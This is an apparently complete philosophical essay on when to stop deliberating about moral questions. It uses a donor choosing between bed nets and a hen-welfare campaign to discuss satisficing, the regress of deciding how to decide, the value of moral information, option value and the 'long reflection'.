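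Philosophers who want a moral version of "enough", usually to make morality less demanding, also disagree about what to measure. *When Enough Is Not Enough* contrasts Slote's threshold for how much good an act does with Richard Chappell's threshold for how much it burdens the agent. It rejects both and proposes a minimum ratio of good done to burden.

The donor choosing between nets and hens doesn't need to settle most of this dispute. If she stops because she hasn't found a better view and doesn't expect to find one easily, both Slote and his critics can accept her decision. Slote's stronger claim also looks less plausible for moral views than for snacks. It is hard to keep believing that a hen's misery counts for little, just because that view was good enough, while admitting that the case for the opposite view is better.

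### What could make a moral view good enough?

Simon suggested setting a separate minimum for each value when values have no common scale. Someone comparing jobs can set minimums for salary, climate, prestige and so on, and take a job that meets them all. She doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. The donor could similarly require a moral view to pass several tests.

One test is whether a donor's view fits her considered judgments, meaning those she makes calmly and still holds after thinking about them. Suppose she is drawn to the principle that a month of suffering counts the same in any animal. She works out that this would have her let a child die to free enough hens, and she can't accept that. She has to give up the principle, give up the judgment, or find a relevant difference between the cases. The philosopher John Rawls called the state in which principles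 and judgments fit together "reflective equilibrium". But a donor who gives up the principle and a donor who gives up the judgment can both reach it, and they may then support different charities.

She could also ask whether the view survives the objections she knows about. This test guards against stopping at the first attractive argument. But the result depends heavily on what she has read and whom she has talked to, and a stubborn person will pass sooner than a fair-minded one.

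The least demanding test is whether the views she still takes seriously agree about this decision. Suppose the nets are worth 10 in her units, and the campaign is worth 2, 5 or 8 depending on which of three weights she gives to a hen's misery. She buys nets in every case, so she can send the money without choosing among the weights. If she also took seriously a weight that made the campaign worth 14, she would have to think further or find some way to act while unsure. The agreement settles only this year's gift, because if the campaign becomes more effective next year, the same three weights may no longer all lead her to buy nets.

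The donor can't calculate how high to set any of these standards. Ferguson's seller can, because he knows how good future offers are likely to be. She doesn't know what moral views she has yet to encounter, and she would need a moral view to score them.

Adjusting the standard with experience is also riskier for her than for the seller. When he gets only low offers, he learns what his house will sell for, so he has good reason to lower his price. When she can't find a view that survives the objections, her standard may be too high because no view survives them all, or she may just be tired, and the difficulty feels much the same either way. Raising the standard makes more sense, because if three incompatible views all pass easily, she has good reason to think her tests are too weak.

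The standard for a good-enough answer is itself a value judgment. Simon saw a version of this problem in Milwaukee in the mid-1930s, where the school board and the public works department jointly managed the city's playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's purpose but kept quarrelling over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play with adult guidance. Neither could measure how much each kind of spending contributed to the shared aim, so each judged by a more immediate goal. Simon concluded that nothing uniquely determines these immediate goals, and that self-interest and the desire for power can influence them.

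The donor's friends might disagree in much the same way about when she has thought enough. One friend treats moral intuitions as the main evidence in ethics, so he wants her view to fit them closely. Another suspects that people's intuitions about hens come from being used to eating them, and cares more about whether the donor treats similar suffering alike. Each friend's standard makes that friend's conclusion easier to reach. The donor has interests too, and may find she has met her standard just when the answer costs her little or flatters her.

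Some standards are still better than others. She could choose one that both sides would accept, such as being able to state the other side's best argument to that side's satisfaction, and write it down before she knows which charity it favours. These precautions make the result harder to rig, but both sides may share a mistake.

### Which options should come first?

A satisficer stops partway through a list of options, so the order of the list matters. In *Reasons Not to Consider Our Options* (*Journal of the American Philosophical Association*), Seidman (2020) argues that a person may have good reason not to consider an option even when it is the one she has most reason to choose. When a choice involves goods whose loss nobody could make up to her in kind, he recommends that she start with only "no-regrets" options and consider others only once the disadvantages of this restriction have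 become intolerable.

Suppose the donor could raise another £5,000 by selling her late father's violin. The money would buy a different violin, but it wouldn't replace that one. On Seidman's rule, she first looks at what she could give from her savings or by working extra hours, without asking how many nets the violin is worth. If those options fall too far short, she adds selling the violin to her options.

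Seidman thinks this attitude helps explain some of the intuitions behind deontological morality, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. He thinks it also helps explain a common complaint about thought experiments in moral philosophy. A story that offers only two terrible options makes the reader start with choices a sensible person would consider last, if at all.

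The rule can make a decision easier and more humane, but Seidman openly accepts that the option it leaves out may be the best one. The rule also depends on what counts as intolerable. If the donor thinks that each child she fails to save is an intolerable loss, she has to immediately consider selling the violin, but if she thinks her duty to strangers is limited, she may never have to.

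## Does deciding how long to think lead to an endless regress?

When the donor gave herself until Sunday, she decided how long to think, and she could have thought about that decision too. She might have used Monday evening to compare deadlines, after first considering whether a whole evening was too long. Satisficing doesn't remove the regress, because she has to set an aspiration level, and she could deliberate about that as well.

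The worry can be put as an argument:

1. An act is rational only if the agent reached it by a procedure that was rational for her to use.
2. A procedure is rational for her to use only if she rationally chose it.
3. Choosing a procedure is itself an act.
4. Every choice takes at least some minimum amount of time, and her time is limited.
5. So before she could do anything rationally, she would have to make an endless series of earlier choices, and she has no time for them.

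If the argument works, nobody with limited time has ever acted rationally. But someone who pulls her hand off a hot stove seems to act rationally, so at least one premise is probably false. Most replies reject premise 2. Anyone who rejects it then has to explain what makes a procedure rational to use when the agent didn't choose it.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes the regress as a ladder of decision problems. The bottom rung is what to do, for example how much to save for retirement this year. The next rung is how to decide that, and the one above is how to pick a way of deciding. He thinks a good reply should identify which of these problems the agent really faces and show that it normally has a rational answer. The problem should also be one that someone with limited powers could plausibly face, a condition the most mathematical reply has trouble meeting.

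### A model that contains every level

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) starts from Savage's question about the digit of π. Economists had begun to explain imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure, given the time and effort of deciding. The obvious objection is that if finding the best act is too hard for people, finding the best procedure presumably is too.

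In an example of Lipman's, a man can take $100 or gamble on a 500-digit number. The gamble pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The number determines which option is better, but he can't tell which by looking at it, so he can also test it. He may not know how long the test takes or whether his computer can run it, and he could buy a book of algorithms to find out. Whenever an economist modeling his choice adds an option, she also has to add his uncertainty about it and his ways of reducing that uncertainty, which are new options.

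Lipman asked whether there is a set of options *O* that needs no more additions. In symbols, such a set satisfies

$$O = D(N(O))$$

where *N*(*O*) is everything the agent doesn't know about the options in *O*, and *D* gives all his ways of acting or learning in the face of that ignorance. Lipman proved that such a set exists as long as no single computation can reveal too much at once. It usually lies beyond levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. Imagine a procedure that does one computation belonging to level 1, then one belonging to level 2, and so on upwards without end. It belongs to no numbered level, so Lipman adds a level above all of them, then further levels above that, and shows that the additions eventually stop.

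He argues that once the model contains every option, we can consistently assume that the agent takes the one that looks best to him. The agent may be badly mistaken about his options, but he would hardly pick one he thought was worse. So premise 2 fails, because the agent can compare acts and procedures together without first choosing a procedure for comparing them.

This result helps the economist more than the donor. In Lipman's account, the economist works through the endless sequence so the agent never has to. But the proof gives no method for constructing the final set, and it takes the agent's first impressions of his options as given. The donor doesn't trust her first impression of how much an evening's thought would help. Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure, so some doubt always remains. Thorstad objects that the higher problems soon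 take more effort to solve than they are worth, and that real people rarely engage with them.

### Thinking as one of the options

In practice people stop after a step or two. Holly Smith raised the question in *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?* (1991). The philosopher Hanti Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, sees the problem as explaining what would make it rational to stop at a finite level. Roughly, he answers that a thinker may stop once one of her available acts is not obviously worse than thinking more about how to think. The donor can then settle on Sunday without proving that it is the best deadline. This answer also rejects premise 2, but it depends heavily on what she finds obvious, so a tired donor and an anxious one would stop at different points.

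Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, reaches a similar conclusion by counting further deliberation as one of the options in a choice. In Harris's example, a man on his way to an important presentation, with no time to spare, sees a five-cent coin on the street. He can pick it up, walk on, or deliberate further. Because deliberating is itself an option, he can't avoid choosing. Every decision is therefore forced, like that of someone beside a railway switch as the train approaches. Harris's rule is "when forced, do your best", which means taking whichever option, including more thought, appears best given your current considerations. If that option is more thought, the agent thinks for a while and then faces another forced choice.

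The rule would be useless if more thought always looked best. Harris answers that thinking has downsides, and the agent can often see that they outweigh anything she could gain from it. The man can't gain more than five cents by thinking about the coin, and he would pay more than that to avoid arriving late and flustered. He can know this while remaining unsure, at every level, whether he should pick the coin up. Likewise, a man who sees a child drowning in a shallow river can tell that delaying the rescue matters more than anything he might work out about his new shoes.

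Harris contrasts this with the rule that you should reason as far as you can, which a passage by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman suggests. That rule ends the regress, because everyone's ability to reason is limited, but it would leave the first man sitting in the gutter until he was exhausted.

Harris even applies the argument to a being that can think without limit, using only a little energy. If it always chose to think further, it would use up the universe and have nothing left to apply its conclusions to. Harris has no answer for a being that thinks without using any resources, but considers such a being physically impossible.

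Harris also expects deliberation to become less valuable as it goes on, because the agent either becomes less uncertain or learns that thinking isn't helping. This is plausible for most decisions, but Hay and colleagues' example of the simulated trials shows that it doesn't always hold.

A more serious difficulty is that the rule relies on an unreflective judgment about whether to reflect. Harris openly assumes that people can make this judgment. Some such assumption is probably unavoidable, since a person who had to reason before doing anything could never begin to reason. But the rule is then only as good as the person's sense of when thinking is worthwhile, and people get very little feedback on moral questions that could improve that sense.

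### Rational procedures and irrational acts

Thorstad connects the regress with a second puzzle, about how a sensible method can lead to a poor choice. A traveller wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She plans to take the first one that qualifies. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a mediocre one at the top of her price range. Her method was sensible and saved her time, but she would probably switch if she compared the two rooms. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation isn't worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad wants to preserve Knight's insight without the contradiction.

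Thorstad rejects two common strategies. The first, which he calls indirection, counts an act as rational whenever it results from a rational procedure. Simon took this view, which makes the traveller's booking rational. Thorstad objects with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. They seem to be somewhat aware that they could be wrong, because they take longer and feel less sure than people who get a version without the trap. Letting quick answers through is also a reasonable policy, since checking all of them would take too much effort. So these people may have managed their thinking rationally and still reasoned badly to a bad answer, but a defender of indirection has to call the reasoning and the answer rational too.

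The other strategy, weakening, lowers the standard so that an act is rational if it is good enough. The social theorist Jon Elster used it against the regress, proposing that at some level the agent decides, as a satisficer, to stop deliberating. Thorstad raises the usual objection that this standard lets a house seller turn down free money. He also doubts that it stops the regress, because a satisficer needs an aspiration level, an order of search and a way of adjusting her standard, and she can deliberate about each of these. If Elster means only that people may act without deliberating at a higher level, Thorstad agrees, but says a solution to the regress has to show this.

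Thorstad's own proposal in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* is level separation. We judge the booking against other bookings and the method of search against other methods, and in each case the rational option is the best one. The traveller searched rationally but booked irrationally, which is no contradiction because the two verdicts are about different things. This rejects premise 1, since an act's rationality no longer comes from the procedure behind it. On most views, a person faces only the first few levels of deliberation, because she can't respond to reasons at higher ones. Even if she could, the best option at a high level would often be to do nothing. Thorstad's example is twelfth-order deliberation, which would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth attempting. At the lower levels she can rely largely on feelings, such as a sense that an answer came too easily.

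Level separation has some harsh results. Thorstad describes a mother whose attention is so taken up by her job, her children's schooling and the food bills that she borrows too much and her family loses its home. On his view she acted irrationally, although she divided her attention as well as anyone could. He softens this by arguing that how she decided should usually count at least as much as what she did, including when we ask whether leaving her homeless would be unfair.

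I find this the most convincing explanation of where the argument goes wrong. But while it gives the donor a standard for judging her decision to stop on Sunday, it doesn't give her a way to find out whether the decision meets that standard.

### Settling the policy beforehand

Engineers have a more practical reply, which is to do most of the higher-level thinking before the problem arrives. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide a machine's time into three parts:

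$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm}$$

The machine spends *t_e* working on the problem, *t_m* planning how to work on it, and *t_mm* finding the best split of time between those two activities. Finding the split doesn't start a regress because the researchers solved the equations in advance, so the machine only has to put numbers into a formula. They treat *t_mm* as a small constant.

Their simplest case has no planning and concerns only when to stop, as when a doctor needs a computed result for an urgent treatment. The quality of the result after *t* seconds is 1 − *e*^(−*kt*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, and each second of delay costs *c*. If *k* is larger than *c*, the best time to stop is

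$$t^* = \frac{\ln(k/c)}{k}.$$

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the machine should work for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If delay reduces the value twice as fast, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, for a net value of only 0.02. Horvitz and Breese allow 0.01 seconds for finding the stopping time. At the slower rate, this reduces the net value by 0.0004, so finding the stopping time faster would gain almost nothing.

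When planning speeds up the work, the machine should plan until one more second of planning saves only one second of work. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes without a plan and 100/(1 + *m*) minutes after *m* minutes of planning. Planning for 9 minutes gives the shortest total, 19 minutes, because it leaves 10 minutes of work. Planning for 19 minutes would leave 5 minutes of work, but the total would rise to 24.

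Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality applies the same idea to the whole agent. If *P_M* is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and *V*(*p*, *E*) is how well the machine does with program *p* in environment *E*, the standard picks out the best program:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P_M} V(p, E).$$

Premise 2 fails for the parcel sorter because its designer has already chosen which networks it runs and in what order. The sorter therefore doesn't have to decide how long to look at a zip code.

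The designer also has limited time and could worry about how long to spend on the design. But 100 hours of design spread over a million parcels comes to 0.36 seconds each, far less than thinking afresh about each one would take. A learning process can also do part of the designer's job by trying out policies and keeping those that score well, but it needs a score to judge them by. AI developers train stopping habits into language models in broadly this way, and people get many of their own from upbringing and experience.

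### When the higher question is about value

In the engineers' examples, the same standard applies at every level of reasoning. Planning and working are both judged by how good the result is and how long it takes, so a doubt several levels up soon stops being worth resolving.

The donor may also doubt how to choose when moral views disagree. Suppose that this year the nets are worth 11, while the campaign is worth 4 on one moral view and 28 on another, and she finds the two views equally likely. If she averages them, the campaign is worth 16 and she should fund it. If she follows a more cautious rule that gives three quarters of the weight to the lower figure, the campaign is worth 10 and she should buy nets. She may be unsure which rule is correct, then unsure how to act given that uncertainty, and so on. This regress doesn't depend on premise 4, because her doubts would remain even if thinking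 took no time or effort. The time and effort of thinking can give her a reason to stop, but they don't settle which rule is correct.

It is also easy to end this regress with a rule that gives terrible answers. Harris describes one that always goes by the worst available result. When applied to a choice among rules, it selects itself at every level, so someone who accepts it always has an answer.

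Philip Trammell made a better proposal in 2021, which Harris explains and criticises. Each level of rules gives an act a range of values. Under certain conditions, these ranges narrow towards a single number, called a fixed point, which the agent can treat as the act's value. This happens in the donor's case if she is undecided between the same two rules, averaging and caution, at every level.

| Level | Cautious value of the campaign | Average value of the campaign |
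|---|---|---|
| The two moral views | 4 | 28 |
| Rules for choosing between views | 10 | 16 |
| Rules for choosing between those rules | 11.5 | 13 |
| One level higher | 11.875 | 12.25 |

The figures converge on 12, so she should fund the campaign. She can stop at the third row. Both figures are above 11 by then, and later values always fall between earlier ones, so no higher level can reverse the result.

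The conditions are demanding, though. According to Harris, the agent must take seriously the same finite set of theories at every level. Each theory has to give every act a definite value on a common scale, and small changes at one level may cause only small changes at the next. Each theory's value for an act must also fall strictly between the highest and lowest values from the level below. If the donor is instead torn between always taking the lower figure and always taking the higher one, the campaign is worth 4 or 28 at every level, so moving up a level never narrows the gap.

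Harris doubts that many people's beliefs are orderly enough to meet these conditions. Harris also objects that, even where the conditions hold, someone looking at a coin or a drowning child can't be expected to work out a fixed point. The second objection applies less to the donor, who has until Sunday and may need only three rows, but the first applies to her fully. If she suspects that no number of hens could outweigh a child, she has no common scale for the 4 and the 28. She can still do what seems best to her now, but she could doubt that rule too, and Harris concedes that this doubt could start another regress.

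## How much is further thought about values worth?

If the donor can score her moral views on a common scale, she can put a number on the value of learning which of them is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord set out the method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They use the term "moral information" for anything that ought to change what a person believes about at least one fundamental moral claim, or how strongly she believes it. This could be an argument or an experience, such as an afternoon in a shed full of caged hens.

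The method uses the donor's credences, which are her degrees of belief in each moral theory, written as numbers that add up to 1. It also uses each option's choiceworthiness under each theory, a number for how strongly that theory favours the option. She calculates an option's expected choiceworthiness as she would its expected utility, with her credences as the probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues argue that she should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, provided choiceworthiness is comparable across theories.

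Suppose she is considering an inquiry *I* with possible results *j*, and let CW*ᵢ*(*A*) be the choiceworthiness of option *A* on theory *Tᵢ*. The inquiry is worth

$$V(I)=\sum_j P(j)\,\max_A \sum_i P(T_i\mid j)\,CW_i(A)\;-\;\max_A\sum_i P(T_i)\,CW_i(A).$$

As in Good's proof about free information, the first term is the value she expects from choosing after the inquiry, and the second is the value she expects from choosing now. Neither the proof nor the formula covers an inquiry that changes what she cares about.

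### A worked example

The donor has a credence of 0.6 in *T₁*, the view that a hen's misery counts for little, and 0.4 in *T₂*, the view that it counts for a lot.

| | Score on *T₁* | Score on *T₂* | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Cage campaign | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

Only the gap within each column affects her choice, so the zero doesn't mean that nets do no good on *T₂*. She would make the same choice if both scores in that column were 50 points higher.

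As things stand, she buys nets, which has an expected value of 6 points. If she could find out which theory is right, there is a 60 per cent chance she would buy nets and gain 10 points, and a 40 per cent chance she would fund the campaign and gain 8. That averages 9.2 points, so finding out is worth 3.2.

A realistic inquiry would leave her less than certain. Suppose a month of reading would point her to the right theory 75 per cent of the time, whichever theory that is. The reading has a 55 per cent chance of favouring *T₁*, in which case she buys nets, as she would have done anyway. It has a 45 per cent chance of favouring *T₂*, which would raise her credence in *T₂* to two thirds. The campaign would then be worth 6.67 and the nets 3.33, so she would switch to the campaign and expect to gain 3.33. Multiplying this gain by the 45 per cent chance of switching gives 1.5, which is the most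 she should give up for the month of reading.

### How reliable is moral inquiry?

In the book's main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give either to bed nets or to campaigns for cage-free eggs. Nets provide an extra year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. Every $100 spent on campaigns keeps 3,800 hens out of cages for about a year each. She is 99 per cent sure that this has no value, but has 1 per cent credence that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen, which would make the campaigns worth 3.8 million years. Their expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so she should buy nets.

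But if the 1 per cent view is right, buying nets forgoes a further 3.7 million years' worth of good. Certainty about the question is therefore worth 1 per cent of that, or 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through nets. MacAskill and colleagues then suppose that she can only look up which side the philosophical literature favours, and calculate what this is worth if the literature is imperfectly reliable.

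| How often the literature is right | Worth of consulting it |
|---|---|
| Always | $3.7 million |
| 90 per cent | $2.3 million |
| 75 per cent | $0.3 million |
| 70 per cent | nothing |

At 70 per cent, she would buy nets whatever she read. The figures fall steeply because she starts out so sceptical about hens that she would expect most results in their favour to be wrong.

The reliability of moral inquiry therefore matters a great deal, but nobody can measure it directly without an agreed way to check the answers. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a person consider how many months she has spent on moral questions, how often she changed her mind, and how much each change affected what she did. They accept that some people who often change their minds may be too impressed by new arguments, but reply that overconfidence, self-interest and conformity also keep people holding views they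 should give up. Both points seem right to me. But the donor still can't learn from a count of past changes how many of them brought her closer to the truth.

They also apply the method to Sophie, a student choosing between aid work abroad and a career in law that would let her support her family. On their figures, she should be willing to spend a little over 16 of her 40 working years studying ethics if that would make her certain how to weigh the two. They don't recommend this, because 16 years is the most that certainty could be worth to her, and she might learn most of what she needs in the first few.

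To know when to stop, then, Sophie has to compare the next year's study with what it would cost her. The same goes for the donor. If *r* is the chance that her inquiry points to the right theory, its worth in her example is

$$V = 6.8r - 3.6$$

as long as this is positive, which requires *r* to be above about 0.53. Suppose a second month of reading would raise *r* from 0.75 to 0.80. Both months together are worth 1.84, but the second adds only 0.34. If each month costs her 0.5, she should read for one month and stop, although two months would still be better than none.

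### Comparing one theory's scores with another's

These sums are correct only if a point on *T₁* is worth the same as a point on *T₂*. Suppose the donor decides that she has been understating *T₂* and doubles its scores, so that the campaign is worth 16 on that theory. Overall, the campaign now scores 8.8 and the nets score 6. The same month of reading can help her only if it favours *T₁*, and there is a 55 per cent chance that it will. The nets would then be worth about 2 points more than the campaign, so the month is worth 1.1 points.

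If spending the month on reading loses 1.3 units of value on the scale of *T₁*, she should do the reading if she uses the original scores and skip it if she uses the doubled ones. Her stopping point moves only because she compared the theories differently. She has learned nothing new about hens or children, and the reading is just as reliable as before.

Doubling the scores raises the value of certainty from 3.2 to 3.6, but it lowers the value of the reading, because the reading can be wrong and wrongly switching to nets now loses her 16 points. The table shows what happens at other scales.

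| Multiplier for *T₂* scores | Choice without the reading | Worth of the reading | Worth paying 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Nets | 0 | No |
| 0.75 | Nets | 0.9 | No |
| 1 | Nets | 1.5 | Yes |
| 1.5 | Campaign | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Campaign | 1.1 | No |
| 4 | Campaign | 0 | No |

The reading is worthless at both extremes. One theory has so much more at stake that she would follow it whatever she read. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, objects to maximizing expected choiceworthiness with an extreme case. A donor has almost no credence in a religion according to which saving one soul from damnation is incomparably better than saving a life. Under this method, she should fund conversions anyway. She would also have little reason to investigate whether the religion is true, since no ordinary evidence could lower her credence enough to change her gift.

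The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes several ways to choose the multiplier. Ted Lockhart proposed one of these, which makes the gap between the best and worst options the same on every theory. The donor's gaps are 6 and 8, so her multiplier is 0.75 and she shouldn't give up 1.3 for the reading. But the gaps depend on which options are available, so adding a third charity could change how she trades off the first two. Over a series of choices, this can leave her worse off on every theory she takes seriously.

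Another way is to find something the theories agree on and give it the same value on each. Tarsney argues that people can often use this method to make precise comparisons between theories that share principles, even if they can't compare every theory with every other. The method seems to suit the donor's views, since a child's life is valuable on both.

MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who thinks an animal's welfare counts for one ten-thousandth as much as a human's, and who then considers the view that the two count equally. He could reach that view by valuing animals 10,000 times more than before, or by valuing humans 10,000 times less. The ratio is the same either way, but much more is at stake if he values animals more. MacAskill and colleagues think a person can reasonably have some credence in either version.

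Their foundation example assumes that a year of human life has the same value on both views. If human life were instead worth a hundredth as much on the view that hens matter, and a hen were still worth a hundredth of a human, certainty about which view is right would be worth about $37,000 rather than $3.7 million.

Harris concludes that theories can be compared only sometimes, and argues that no general method can give every act an exact value, combine theories consistently and always fit our intuitions about how strong our reasons are. So there may be no general formula for what information about values is worth, and people may have to work it out case by case.

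For cases like the donor's, the Happier Lives Institute prefers an approach that avoids a common scale. It asks her to imagine a bargain among advocates for her moral views, each controlling a share of her money proportional to her credence in that view. If they can't agree on anything better, she gives £3,000 to nets and £2,000 to the campaign. This is a sensible way to divide a gift when the views can't be compared. But without a common scale, she can't add up the value of a month's reading across the views and judge whether the total justifies the reading.

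She can at least check how much the comparison matters. Giving up 1.3 for the month is worthwhile at any multiplier between about 0.92 and 1.75. If she also thinks multipliers well outside that range are reasonable, she can't use the sum to decide whether to read.

### When the same question comes up again

If she had ten times as much to give, every score would be ten times higher, and the month would be worth 15 instead of 1.5. The same books would take her no longer to read, so someone with a large budget generally has more reason to think about values than someone with a small one.

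The same is true of someone who will face the question many times. If the donor makes the same choice every year for 20 years, and what she learns stays relevant, a month of reading before the first gift is worth 1.5 × 20 = 30, or 22 on the doubled scores. She should give up 1.3 for the month on either scale, and at any multiplier between about 0.4 and 3.3. She can therefore be sure the month is worthwhile while still being quite unsure how to compare the theories. Later months on the same question would probably teach her less, so she shouldn't necessarily spend one on it every year.

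A public answer could guide many people's choices at once. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that the world spends less than 0.05 per cent of its income on the question of what we ought to do, and they count more research on it among the most important moral priorities of our time. As evidence that such research can matter, they cite the influence of Locke on the American Revolution, Mill on women's suffrage and Marx on communism. These cases show that moral philosophy can have large effects, but not how often it is right. Its reliability matters because, as the foundation example shows, the worth of an inquiry falls quickly when it is often wrong.

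### Choices that can't be undone

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher identified a reason to delay decisions that are hard to reverse. Claude Henry made the same point independently that year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it using the example of a forest that the owner could clear for farming.

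Suppose clearing the forest would earn 40 now and 80 in the next period. Left standing, it is worth 20 now and either 160 or 20 later, with equal chance, depending on what scientists find in it. If the owner has to decide permanently now, clearing is worth 120 and preserving is worth 20 + 90 = 110, so he should clear it. But he can also wait one period and decide once he knows the result. If the forest turns out to be valuable, he keeps it and gets 160. Otherwise he clears it and gets 80. Waiting is therefore worth 20 + 120 = 140, which is 20 more than clearing it now.

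Those 20 points are the option value of waiting. They exist because the owner can't put a cleared forest back and because he expects to learn what the forest is worth. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that in an all-or-nothing choice like this one, the option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. Knowing the answer from the start would be worth 30 points to the owner. He gains only 20 by waiting because, if the forest turns out to be worth little, he has lost a period of farming.

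Leaving out option value can also cause a smaller error than getting other parts of the calculation wrong. The OECD describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica in which Bulte and colleagues found that option value mattered less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

The same reasoning applies to a moral question if the donor expects to make progress on it. Suppose she could put 20 years of gifts into a trust that must always buy nets. On her original scores, the trust is worth 6 × 20 = 120. If she buys nets this year, does her month of reading, and then chooses again each year, she expects 6 from the first gift and 7.5 from each of the other 19. The total is 148.5, or 147.2 after subtracting 1.3 for the reading.

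Under that plan, she can give before she has finished thinking, because this year's gift leaves next year's choice open. If she gives now, she loses at most the 1.5 that finishing the reading would have added to this one gift. If waiting would do more harm than that, for example because children would go without nets this malaria season, she should give now.

Waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that a government that delays action on climate change avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't undo. If a child dies while the donor is still reading, no later gift can reverse that, so waiting isn't safe just because she keeps her money.

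### When should a "long reflection" end?

The largest proposal of this kind is the "long reflection", which Toby Ord and William MacAskill have each proposed. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level. It would then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything momentous and irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Ord has written of centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned a million years. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) cites a description by the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which suggests tens of thousands of years.

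The case for such long periods is that we may lose little by waiting, compared with what is at stake. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. Spending a million of them on reflection would use up a thousandth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it made the rest just over 0.1 per cent better. People who settled the galaxy with mistaken values could lose far more than a thousandth of the future's value.

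But the risk of catastrophe during reflection may matter more than the lost time. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year of a catastrophe that ends everything, humanity has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years of reflection. Each further century of thought then reduces the expected value of the future by 0.01 per cent, a thousand times as much as the lost time does. On these figures, reflection should end when another century is likely to improve the future by less than about 0.01 per cent. This stopping rule is clear, but nobody knows how to estimate the improvement.

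The claim that the delay is a small loss also assumes a moral view. A million years is about 40,000 generations, and all of them would have to go without whatever humanity had put off. That loss is small if people in the distant future count as much as anyone else, but huge if we owe much more to people alive now. The reflection is meant to settle such questions, but we would have to take a position on this one to decide how long the reflection should last.

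In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) objects that nobody could hold the world still in this way. Many small choices, each easy to reverse, can add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. He argues that preventing this for centuries would take what amounts to a world government, with far more power than it would need to prevent nuclear war. Stocker expects that this would take authoritarian institutions, because they would have to stop people and groups from acting in their own interests. They would have to suppress much of the ordinary competition through which people try out new ways of living.

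Hanson's other main objection is that the reflection might never end. He takes the plan to require a strong consensus before humanity acts again. In that case a small group could veto every proposal to finish, and by then many people might have come to see a static world of discussion as the right way to live. Stocker asks why people who could keep up a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years "would ever want to stop". A longer reflection is more likely to become permanent. If the chance of this were 1 per cent each century, the chance that the reflection could still end would fall to about 37 per cent after 10,000 years.

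The long pause might also make people worse at thinking about values. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. If so, later centuries of reflection would be less reliable than earlier ones. A commenter on Hanson's post worried that the ideas that spread most effectively would come to dominate, in which case the ideas people agreed on would be catchy but not necessarily right.

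One reply in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* is that Hanson rejects the idea because he doesn't much want the future to go well by present human values. That may explain why he gives the benefits little weight, but it doesn't answer his point about the veto.

Ord's own account suggests a better answer, which is that the reflection could end at different times for different decisions, just as the donor can buy nets this year and still refuse to set up the trust. In the passages Hanson quotes, Ord asks humanity to be confident enough in the broad shape of its aims before each bold and potentially irreversible step, not to settle every moral question first. Ord also thinks a bare minimum of binding international rules might be enough to keep humanity safe from extinction, though Hanson objects that the reflection would need much more.

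This answer leaves it unclear whose confidence counts. Ord finds it useful to imagine humanity as a single agent. A single agent can notice when it has become confident, but billions of people with different credences need a procedure, such as a vote. If the pause lasts until a large majority ends it, a minority can prolong it indefinitely. Having the pause lapse on a set date unless a majority renews it would prevent this, but would give people who benefit from an early start a reason to campaign against renewal.

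Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to give people longer to consider especially important decisions. A treaty against launching ships to other stars for the next 50 years would be one example, and everyone would know when it ended. A treaty against every change that might prove irreversible would be much harder to follow or to end, because people would disagree about which changes it covered.

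## What if reflection changes values instead of discovering them?

The calculations about the donor's month of reading held the scores on each theory fixed. But an afternoon in a shed of caged hens might simply change what she cares about, and then neither those calculations nor Good's theorem would apply.

### One choice with two scores

Suppose the nets are worth 10 and the campaign 5 by the donor's present values. The nets are worth 2 and the campaign 9 by the values she may later hold. A month of reflection has a 50% chance of replacing her present values with the later ones, in which case she would switch from the nets to the campaign. For simplicity, assume the month teaches her no facts and takes no effort.

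| Values used for scoring | Buy nets now | Reflect, then choose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present values | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| The values she would hold after reflecting | 6 | 9.5 | +3.5 |
| The values she would hold in each outcome | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

Reflection gives her a one-half chance of losing 5 points by her present values, but a one-half chance of gaining 7 by the values she would hold afterwards.

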